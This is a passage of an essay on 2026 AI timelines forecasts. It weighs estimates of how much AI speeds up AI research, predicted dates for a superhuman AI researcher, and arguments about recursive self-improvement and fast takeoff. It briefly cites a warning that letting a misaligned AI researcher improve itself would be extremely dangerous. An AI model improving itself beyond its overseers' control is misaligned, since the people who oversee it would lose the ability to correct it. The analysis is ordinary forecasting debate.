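Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. One gets nearly the same number by applying the 80% to the acceleration as a power:

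$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

Starting from 1.4 instead of 2 gives a speedup of about 1.3. If progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, AI accounts for roughly 41% of it (0.7/1.7). At 1.3 times, AI accounts for about 23%. Bostrom's crossover, where the system contributes most of the improvement, would come at a factor of two. But doubling the pace of research is not by itself a fast takeoff, which requires each speedup to keep producing further speedups.

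Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended Soares in 2023, all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

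They reached the date by extrapolating several quantities:

| What they extrapolated | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| "Research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| How much extra speed each gain in general capability brings | July or December 2027 |
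| Their full model, matched to a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

None of these describes an AI's goals, which hardly affect when the takeoff starts but matter a great deal to how it ends. Goals come up later in the forecast, in a warning that companies are not on track to align such an AI researcher and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would be extremely dangerous.

The group's earlier updates are also about ability. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they began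 to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers. They doubted time horizons because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a programmer.

Even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The group had published its probabilities in advance, acknowledged that they were badly wrong, and revised its view, which is more than most people in this argument have done. But the METR report was the largest single reason for the revision, and that is a lot of weight to put on one heavily redacted study.

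Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the same report similarly. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

Kapoor and colleagues published their essay on 10 November, the same day as Lifland and colleagues' forecast, and the "chasm" in the essay is the most direct challenge to that forecast. METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers, but the forecast also depends on agents' research taste continuing to improve. If agents get much better at running experiments but not at choosing them, people will still have to choose them, and the acceleration should level off. Whether agents have goals of their own has little bearing on whether that happens.

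Byrnes expects language models to help with the search for his missing algorithm about as much as earlier tools such as Google and the programming library PyTorch. METR's estimate suggests that they already help far more than that with improving language models. If some of this help carries over to research on other kinds of AI, progress in language models will affect the date of the takeoff Byrnes fears, even if the AI that takes off is not a language model.
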